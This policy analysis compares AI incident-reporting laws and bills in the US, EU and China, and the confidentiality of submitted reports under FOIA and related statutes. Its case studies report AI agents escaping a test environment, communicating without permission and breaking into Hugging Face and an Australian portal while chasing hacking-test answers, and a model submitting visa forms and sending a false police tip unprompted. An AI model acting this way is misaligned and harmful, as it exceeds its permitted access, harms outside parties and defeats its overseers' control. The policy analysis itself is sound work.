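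The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, falls in between. It keeps California's four categories of reportable incident but no longer requires death or injury for stolen model weights or loss of control. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four categories require no harm.

Other US laws require companies to disclose some AI incidents because of their effects. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA explained in September that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to disclose it under any of these laws if no data leaks and no investor or consumer is harmed.

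### Who must report

SB 53 and the EU both identify developers by the computing power they used in training. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act starts from California's threshold and adds tiers with heavier duties. A "large" developer, for example, has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Moran would instead have the Commerce Department set thresholds, giving particular weight to what a model can do.

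Computing power is easy to measure in advance, and a rule limited to the biggest training runs exempts start-ups and university labs. But such a rule becomes outdated as better training methods let smaller models match what larger ones used to do. A capability test follows the danger more closely, but a company may not know it is covered until someone has tested its model. Another advantage of Moran's bill is that it can cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model. This matters because if a firm strips the safeguards from an openly available model and the result causes damage, the original developer may never hear of it.

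Rules that cover only developers also leave out the people who see an incident first. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A reporting law could require outside testers to tell the developer immediately, and let them report directly to the agency if the developer does nothing.

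California partly provides for this by letting members of the public report incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from anyone else is optional. In July, Hugging Face was this kind of outside reporter, with a detailed log but no suspect. An agency that doesn't have to review victims' reports could miss the earliest evidence it receives.

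### Which body receives the report

Which agency receives the reports affects how incidents are handled. An emergency-management office, such as California's, knows how to coordinate a response but may have few AI specialists. The EU's AI Office supervises the companies that report to it, so it understands their systems, but a company may hesitate to disclose an incident to a regulator that can fine it. Sending every report to the police or an intelligence agency would work for cyberattacks but would make little sense when a model gives dangerous medical advice.

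From January 2027, a developer could have to notify three states and the EU of the same event, with different deadlines and forms. The EU's own rules create a similar difficulty. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member governments agreed to replace a proposed EU-wide portal for cybersecurity and data incidents with one entry point per country, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations on the proposal still had to wait for the European Parliament's position. A developer whose agent exposed personal data might therefore have to report to a national entry point as well as to the AI Office.

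To reduce the duplication, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, but violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Even a federal guidance document could therefore become enforceable in California. The voluntary practices of October 2026 look too loose to qualify because they set no deadline for reporting control incidents.

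The law also needs to name the office that receives reports and the channel for sending them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Such a law would at least have prevented the second mistake.

### How fast

Early notice lets an agency warn other possible victims, ask for evidence before it is routinely deleted, and check whether the activity has stopped. A longer deadline gives the company time to find out what happened and keeps its best engineers working on the incident instead of on paperwork. An agency can act on a brief initial notice long before it needs a full explanation, so these benefits conflict less than they seem to.

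It makes sense to vary the deadline with the danger, as most of these rules do. But California's 24-hour duty applies only when something already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If an agent has taken over a hospital's computers but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer might reasonably conclude that no such incident has occurred, so the 24-hour deadline would not apply even though the danger is obvious.

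When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California counts from discovery of the incident, and the EU Code counts from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Moran bill counts seven days from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open. For events that are still causing danger, 24 hours from a reasonable belief seems achievable. Seventy-two hours is a sensible limit for most others, provided the first report can be brief.

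### The federal position

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous model behaviour. The Trump administration has instead obtained promises from companies and then demanded more of them.

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed up to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

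The Accord sets no deadline for reporting incidents. Officials and the signatories agreed on other deadlines when they met on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, alongside the promised safety teams and auditors, each company is to announce a process for keeping its models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Better controls may help companies notice incidents, but none of these milestones requires companies to report them to the government.

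The demand for disclosure came separately, after the visa-form incident. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

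Congress can create a legal duty to report, as can an agency using powers Congress has given it, but a task force's statement doesn't. Companies still have practical reasons to comply with the statement, since the government buys their products and used an export-control order that summer to shut down Anthropic's models. But it is hard for them to report "immediately" when nobody has defined an incident or named the office to call.

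Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting process, is supposed to supply those details. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and users of popular chatbots try them constantly. If the process covers all of them, officials will receive a very large number of reports about minor incidents.

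Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said on October 17 that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). In November, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the count starts from its creation on October 4 or from the adoption of its charter. As of December 2026, the reporting process is still being designed.

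Congress is considering three approaches. Moran's bill would require a report to the Commerce Department within seven days, or sooner if serious harm were imminent or continuing. Violations could cost up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 as H.R. 9477 (LegiScan, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft that combines transparency rules similar to California's with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Developers would have had to report accidents to the federal testing centre now called CAISSI, with civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation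 bill*.

The FRONTIER Act, that draft's successor, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill would also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, replacing three state deadlines with a federal one. As of early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill, H.R. 9925, since its referral to two House committees on July 23.

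Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would make reporting voluntary. NIST would set up a channel for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report confirmed or suspected incidents, and publish anonymised cases in a database. The database could reveal patterns over several years, but the reports wouldn't help much in an emergency because the bill sets no deadline for companies to submit them. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

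### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The breach is a useful test because its facts are well known. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so the dates below count from then. Some of these rules were not in force, and the bills are only proposals.

| Rule | Would the breach count? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials | August 4, if it had counted |
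| New York and Illinois | Probably not, because their definition is essentially the same | July 23, if it had counted |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | July 25, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| China's rules | Not without serious effects on a network operator in China | July 20, within hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | July 23 |
| Moran bill | Probably, as unauthorised access to systems | July 27 |
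| Warner bill | Probably, but reporting would be voluntary | No deadline |

OpenAI published its first account on July 21, ahead of every deadline in the table that is measured in days. A reporting duty would therefore have done little to speed up its disclosure after July 20. The duty could have changed what the company had to tell officials, and it would also have applied to a developer less willing to go public.

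GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials placed the breach below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. The agents copied private code from Hugging Face, but the definition's triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require death or physical injury, and the breach caused neither. The damage was also far below the $1 billion specified in the definition.

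The deception trigger comes closest to applying, because the agents spent six days on OpenAI's own networks and some had been communicating without permission since at least late May. But escaping from a test environment does not necessarily count as deceiving the developer. Any deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and the company makes that judgement first.

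In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure or infringe fundamental rights, and arguably did no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Code is voluntary, so it cannot add a category of serious incident to the Act.

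A company in OpenAI's position could also argue that the AI Act does not cover the breach, because the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the main model involved was an unreleased research model. But Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, was also involved. Legislators could settle this dispute by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition and stating that it covers models under test.

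The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the breach, but its definitions section leaves "loss of control" undefined. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that phrase after the breach, arguing that it confuses real autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing a task that people gave it. The models were trying to score well on a hacking test. A company's lawyers could use her point as a legal defence, arguing that the company never lost control of a model that was still pursuing its assigned goal.

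Moran's wording handles this better because it lists behaviours, including circumventing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access. It excludes behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to provoke it, if the model isn't in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act if it were. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to make the agents attack another company, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

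The bill might even have required an earlier report. OpenAI's internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, and the Commerce Department had designated the models involved, the seven-day deadline would have fallen in early June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Time to detect and time to report

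In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this roughly two to three months later, in late September, and reported it in October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay before detection.

Shortening California's 15-day reporting deadline to New York's 72 hours would save at most 12 days. That is worthwhile when an agent is still active, but it is a small part of a delay like the one in Philadelphia. A police force that receives a false tip needs to know the tip is false before acting on it, and by late September the force may have finished with the matter.

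The visa-form incident had a similar delay. The model submitted its first application in May, and Anthropic told the State Department in October. Those dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting, so a report should give the date of the event, the date someone first noticed signs of it and the date the company understood what it was. California's form requires only the date of the incident. Under Moran's bill, the developer would report when it discovered the relevant information. An agency that collected all these dates could see which companies find their own incidents quickly and which depend on outsiders to find them.

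Legislators could also require developers to look for incidents, by monitoring high-risk tests as they run and searching old logs when another company discloses a new kind of incident. An agency that circulates a victim's technical traces could set a deadline for every developer to reply, even those that found nothing. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions to its developer, which would help victims report to the right company. These duties would cost developers more than filing a form, because they would have to store and search logs, but the Philadelphia and Hugging Face cases suggest that the longer delays occur in detecting incidents.

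A strict reporting deadline can discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely will discover more incidents, file more reports and look worse than a rival that hardly checks. Regulators should therefore treat a low number of reports with some suspicion, and penalise companies for failing to monitor their agents as well as for failing to report incidents.

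### A short first notice, then the details

Staged reporting resolves much of the argument over speed and accuracy. The company sends a short notice with the facts it has, adds to it as the investigation proceeds, and files a final account once it understands the causes. Because the first notice does not cover causes, this approach answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce early, inaccurate reports.

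OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows how waiting to report can delay the response. In its apology to Australia, the company acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. In a first notice, it could have reported only that an agent had entered the portal, when it did so, whether it still had access and whom to call. Officials could have started checking their own records that day.

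California's form is already close to such a notice. It covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, which makes it easier to send uncertain findings. The form would be more useful in an emergency if it also covered whether the activity has stopped and which outside systems it may have reached.

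The rules differ on follow-up reports. California lets a developer that learns more file an amended report but doesn't require it. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to require supplementary reports as material information became available, including the steps taken to reduce the risk. Under the EU Code, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. China's rules also let operators send basic facts first, and require a summary within 30 days after they finish handling the incident.

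The EU's approach seems best, because an optional supplement lets a company satisfy the law with one vague paragraph. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have used a first notice on July 21 to identify the attacker as a set of its own models under test, say that it was stopping the test runs and admit that it didn't yet know what else the models had reached. The first four-weekly update would have been due in mid-August, before OpenAI published its technical report.

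Early notices will contain mistakes, and an agency should let companies correct them without treating each correction as evidence of concealment. Otherwise lawyers will remove anything uncertain from the first notice, including suspicions that could help another victim check its systems. But a knowingly false statement should carry a penalty at every stage.

### Near misses and internal testing

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would also expand incident reporting, require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News. The announcement doesn't specify which new events companies would have to report, and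 SB 53's definition remains in effect until the legislature changes it.

The argument for requiring companies to report near misses is that luck can determine whether a failure causes harm. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, but the failure inside Anthropic would have been the same if one had gone through. If the law requires a report only after harm occurs, authorities learn about the failure late, and perhaps from a much worse case. GovAI adds that the public heard about the recent incidents only because researchers, victims, government evaluators or the companies themselves chose to disclose them, even though several reporting laws already existed.

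The argument for including internal tests is simpler, because most of the known incidents happened during them. The obstacle varies by jurisdiction. California's SB 53 already covers models in internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about such use. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the law because it did not meet the requirement of injury or catastrophic harm, so adding the words "internal testing" would change little. The same words could matter a great deal in the EU, where research before release is largely exempt.

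The main objection is that there would be too many reports. Developers run huge numbers of tests, many of them meant to provoke bad behaviour so that engineers can fix it. If every blocked attempt required a report, a careful company would spend much of its time filing them, and the agency would miss the serious cases. CAISSI, with a budget of $10 million a year, could not read thousands of reports closely. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

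The number of cases so far is manageable. Developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, or about two a week, and the TechRadar author counted more than 80, or about five a week. A legal duty would bring in more reports, since companies don't disclose everything voluntarily, and nobody has a reliable count of attempts that safeguards stopped. But if the duty covered only cases in which an agent got past its limits, a small team could probably keep up.

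Vague definitions are the more serious problem. Warner's bill defines an AI safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Almost any discovery of a flaw could meet that test, but a lawyer could almost always argue that it doesn't. To clarify the definition, the bill gives NIST 180 days to publish examples, although they wouldn't be binding. Vagueness does less damage in a voluntary scheme like Warner's than in a law with daily fines.

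Moran's near-miss clause is a cleverer filter. A developer would have to report an event that only luck or an outsider prevented, if the event was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. The clause wouldn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. For example, a developer would have to report an agent that got past the developer's firewall and failed to reach a power company's controls only because the power company happened to be offline, but not an agent that the firewall stopped.

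This cuts the number of reports sharply, but it gives companies a reason to credit their safeguards with stopping an incident whenever they can. The agency also wouldn't learn of cases in which four protections failed and the fifth held. A quarterly summary could cover those cases. Developers would report how many serious attempts their safeguards had blocked, which kinds of safeguard had failed and what they had changed. The agency could then ask for details of anything unusual without receiving a separate report for each attempt.

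The trigger should also cover actions a model takes without instruction, even when they involve no break-in. Moran's bill and the cybersecurity rules focus on unauthorised access, which fits the Hugging Face breach well. But a model that fills in a public visa form or sends a tip to the police may not break into anything. The problem in both cases was that the model acted on the outside world when its operator had not asked it to. The federal definition of a control incident already covers this because it includes significant uninstructed actions. A law could make that definition mandatory for events that reach anyone outside the company, require a first notice within 72 hours, and include worked examples of what counts as "significant", starting with the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip.

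## Keeping submitted information confidential

A first notice filed with the government within 72 hours will include some guesses that prove wrong, and the developer's final report may describe how it trains its models. Anyone, including competitors and lawyers who want to sue the developer, can ask a US federal agency for the documents it holds without giving a reason. A regulator could also use the documents against the developer, a court could order the developer to produce its own copies, and a hacker could steal the government's copies. Laws that prevent one of these often don't prevent the others.

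### From submission to court

Under FOIA, a company's document can go through six stages:

1. The company marks the passages it considers confidential, either when it submits the document or within a reasonable time afterwards. The mark doesn't prove that they are confidential, but the agency must normally contact the company before it releases them.
2. Someone requests the document. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances, although many agencies have backlogs and take much longer.
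3. The agency notifies the company if it might release marked material, as Executive Order 12600 has required since 1987. It can skip this step if it has already decided to withhold the material.
4. The company objects in writing and explains, ideally passage by passage, why an exemption applies.
5. The agency decides. It must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so the requester often gets a redacted copy. If the agency overrules the company, it must explain why and say when it will release the document.
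6. Either side can go to court. A requester normally appeals within the agency first and then sues for release. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. A company that wants to stop a release sues the agency under different rules, which favour the agency more.

*FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (Castellano, 2022) advises companies to consider possible publication whenever they submit confidential information. That is hard in an emergency, when engineers may be sending logs overnight. An incident plan could solve this by stating in advance that the agency will treat agent logs and training details as if they were marked confidential.

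### What Exemption 4 protects

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. Most disputes concern the second group because many courts define trade secrets narrowly in FOIA cases. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, courts have used two definitions, and the narrower one dates from a 1983 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that ruling, a trade secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. A training method might qualify, but an incident timeline would not.

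Under the Supreme Court's current test, information is "confidential" at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Gorsuch (2019) set out this test for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. Lower courts ordered disclosure because it would not cause the shops "substantial competitive harm", a test that courts had used since 1974. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it appears nowhere in the statute.

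The ruling also affects mandatory reports. Since 1992, the D.C. Circuit had protected information that companies gave voluntarily more readily than information they had to provide. Gorsuch saw no persuasive reason to read "confidential" in two such different ways, so a developer's mandatory incident report now gets the same test as a voluntary one.

The Court left open whether the government's assurance is necessary. Under the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, information is not confidential if the company doesn't customarily keep it private. If the company does and the agency gave an assurance, the information is confidential. Without an assurance, such information is still confidential unless the agency indicated when the company submitted it that it would be published.

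An agency's silence therefore helps the company, at least if a court accepts the Justice Department's reading. According to the department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an assurance of confidentiality can be express, such as a notice on an agency's website, or implied by a long history of protecting similar records. A new AI reporting channel has no such history, so its web page should include an express assurance from launch.

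Exemption 4 can protect information even when the public interest in it is very high. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a passengers' group requested documents that the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on when it cleared the plane to fly again. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued June 30, 2022* (the ruling came in 2023) reports that the judges found officials' promises of transparency fell far short of a promise to release the disputed documents. The agency could also withhold some material that its own staff had written, because releasing it would have revealed confidential information. An official's notes of a call with an AI developer could be protected for the same reason.

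Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. The *Argus Leader* made its request before this rule existed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug company's application for approval, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the relevant interests are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. So business harm still matters, although it no longer has to be "substantial". Under this test, an AI developer has a stronger case for protecting the design of a training system, which a rival could copy, than a fact that is merely embarrassing.

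### Criminal penalties, lawsuits and compensation

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It also covers other confidential information about a company's processes, operations and finances. Violators lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. But prosecutions are rare, and the Act doesn't cover most contractors. An agency that hires outside experts to examine a model should therefore bind them to confidentiality by contract.

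Sometimes the agency itself wants to release a document. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing workforce reports that the company had to file as a federal contractor. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold documents but don't require it to, so a company cannot use FOIA to block a release. A company also cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to overturn the agency's decision as unlawful, including on the ground that the release would violate that Act.

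In these "reverse FOIA" suits, judges usually consider only the material the agency had when it decided, and defer to a reasonable decision. A company that sends a two-line objection at the fourth stage may not be able to add evidence later.

If the government discloses a trade secret, it may owe the company compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide research data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without compensation. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade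 secrets. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it submitted earlier. When it submitted data after that period, it knew that the agency could disclose much of the data, but it submitted the data anyway to get its products registered. The Court did not block disclosure even of the data covered by the guarantee, because Monsanto could claim compensation.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) gives legislators a reason to decide early what they will publish. If Congress promises complete secrecy for AI incident reports in 2027 and a later Congress opens the files, developers could claim compensation. A law that states from the outset which parts will become public carries less risk. Some risk would remain because Monsanto received a valuable registration in return for its data, while a developer might have to report incidents without getting a licence in return. That developer could argue that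 advance notice isn't enough, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit comparable to Monsanto's.

### Whether the cybersecurity laws are in force

Congress has written stronger protections for three kinds of security information. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a status for security information that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack or weakness. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers the incident reports that many companies will soon have to send to CISA.

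The 2015 Act was in force on November 23, 2026, but due to expire on December 11. Congress originally gave it ten years, to September 30, 2025, and it has lapsed twice since then (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). The December date comes from a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Anyone relying on the Act after December 11 will need to check whether Congress has renewed it.

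A longer renewal has support, but it isn't clear how it would pass the Senate. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed 50–46 in July, and debate still hadn't begun by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

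Under the Act's expiry clause, information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but information they share during a lapse isn't covered unless Congress restores the protection retroactively. A company's lawyers therefore have to check whether the Act is in force before approving a disclosure, which makes it a poor basis for an emergency channel.

CIRCIA is permanent, but its reporting duty has not begun. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed a September target for publishing the final version, and sent it to the White House budget office on October 1, 2026. The office was still reviewing it on November 10, when Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA had meanwhile added questions about attackers'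 techniques to its incident form. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. They would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Frontier developers seem likely to be covered, but this will not be certain until the rule is published.

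### Comparing the protections

A records exemption only stops the public from getting a document from the government. The table compares how the three US cybersecurity laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules handle such exemptions and four other points.

| Law | Records exemption | Regulatory use | Court discovery | Privilege | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCII (2002 Act) | FOIA, state and local records laws | None without the company's written consent | No direct use of the submission in civil cases without consent; the company's own records stay open to discovery | Submission does not waive it | Federal, state and local officials and contractors who need it for security work; Congress; criminal investigators |
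| 2015 Act | FOIA, state and local records laws | Agencies may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but it may inform cybersecurity rules | No express limit | Submission does not waive it | Government bodies, for cybersecurity and certain serious threats and crimes |
| CIRCIA | FOIA, state and local records laws | None if the information comes solely from the report, unless the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own | Plaintiffs cannot obtain or use the report, or papers created only to prepare it; other records stay open to discovery | Submission does not waive it | CISA and other federal agencies, for purposes similar to the 2015 Act's |
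| California, SB 53 | California's records law only | No limit | No limit | No provision | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General, who may send it to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 78, with EU document-access rules | No blanket exemption; the Commission refuses access if release would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it | Allowed | National court rules apply | No specific provision | The Commission and national authorities; foreign regulators that have confidentiality agreements |

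"Discovery" is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. FOIA's exemptions don't apply to discovery, so a plaintiff can demand from a developer the same report that an agency has refused to give a journalist. A judge may order the plaintiff to keep trade secrets confidential, but the plaintiff's lawyers will still see them. CIRCIA protects the report itself from discovery, but not the logs and emails on which the company based it. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company can write frankly to the government and someone harmed by an AI agent can still prove what happened.

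CIRCIA protects a company's information better if the company reports on time. If it fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA can pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors, who may use them.

The privilege column matters because a company that shows its lawyers' analysis to outsiders normally loses the right to withhold it in court. Most federal courts apply this rule even when the company shows the analysis only to the government. All three cybersecurity laws preserve privilege when a company submits information. SB 53 has no such clause, so a developer should probably send California a factual account instead of its lawyers' investigation report.

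The table also shows that the cybersecurity laws help little with control incidents. To qualify as PCII, information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and be submitted voluntarily. The 2015 Act's definition of a threat indicator fits the technical traces in Hugging Face's log, but it does not obviously cover an explanation of why OpenAI's agents sought the test answers. CIRCIA applies to incidents that jeopardise an information system or the data on it. It might cover the agents' activity on OpenAI's own networks, but not the visa applications, which involved no break-in.

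A developer that voluntarily reports a control incident to CAISSI must therefore rely mainly on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. It may get some extra protection, but only if it has a formal cooperative research and development agreement with the centre. Under such agreements, federal technology-transfer law forbids agencies to disclose a partner's confidential business information and lets them withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. That could protect CAISSI's own tests of a model after an incident.

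SB 53 has a different gap because it exempts reports only from California's records law. If the state forwards a report to the federal government, the federal copy is subject to FOIA, since a state law cannot create a federal exemption. The company would then have to rely on FOIA's Exemption 4 to protect a report that is completely exempt in California.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies these duties to developers' incident reports. However, any EU citizen or resident can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission generally consults the company that wrote a document before releasing it. It must refuse the request if release would undermine the company's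 commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

EU courts do not assume that everything a company submits is secret. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed the EU's medicines agency to release a clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. AI developers have a better argument for confidentiality if the AI Office has opened an investigation, as it did after the Hugging Face breach. Courts have accepted a general presumption of secrecy for some investigation files, such as those in competition cases, and Article 78 expressly protects investigations.

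### A request for a root-cause report

Suppose an agent breaks into a supplier's server during training, and the developer voluntarily sends CAISSI a ten-page report. The report identifies the root cause as the design of the training environment, which rewarded agents for correct answers without checking where the answers came from. The supplier's server held a copy of the answers. The report also includes the scoring code, a timeline and the date a manager read the first alert. A journalist requests the whole report under FOIA.

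Under Exemption 4 alone, the agency would have to go through the report piece by piece. The scoring code is the easiest part because it is commercial, developers keep such code private, and a rival could use it. The code would almost certainly stay secret unless CAISSI had indicated that it would publish the report.

The claim for withholding the manager's date is the weakest. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit held that information isn't commercial merely because its release could have commercial consequences. The risk of a lawsuit therefore wouldn't make the date commercial, and the agency would probably have to release it, along with much of the timeline.

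A judge could either release or withhold the sentence that names the root cause. The company would argue that rivals could learn from it which design to avoid. The journalist would reply that developers already publish explanations this general, and could cite OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach. If such publications become normal, companies will find it harder to show that they customarily keep the causes of incidents private. The judge might well release the general explanation but withhold the details that would let someone rebuild the environment. The journalist would then learn, perhaps several years later, that a faulty reward caused the break-in.

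The result would be different under Senator Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate. Information that a company shares through NIST's official channel would be specifically exempt from FOIA and state records laws. The agency would only have to confirm that the report came through that channel. It would then withhold all ten pages, including the manager's date, without considering whether release would harm anyone. The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm doesn't apply when another statute exempts the information. The bill would also preserve privilege and trade-secret protection, but its confidentiality clause would not keep regulators or plaintiffs from using the report.

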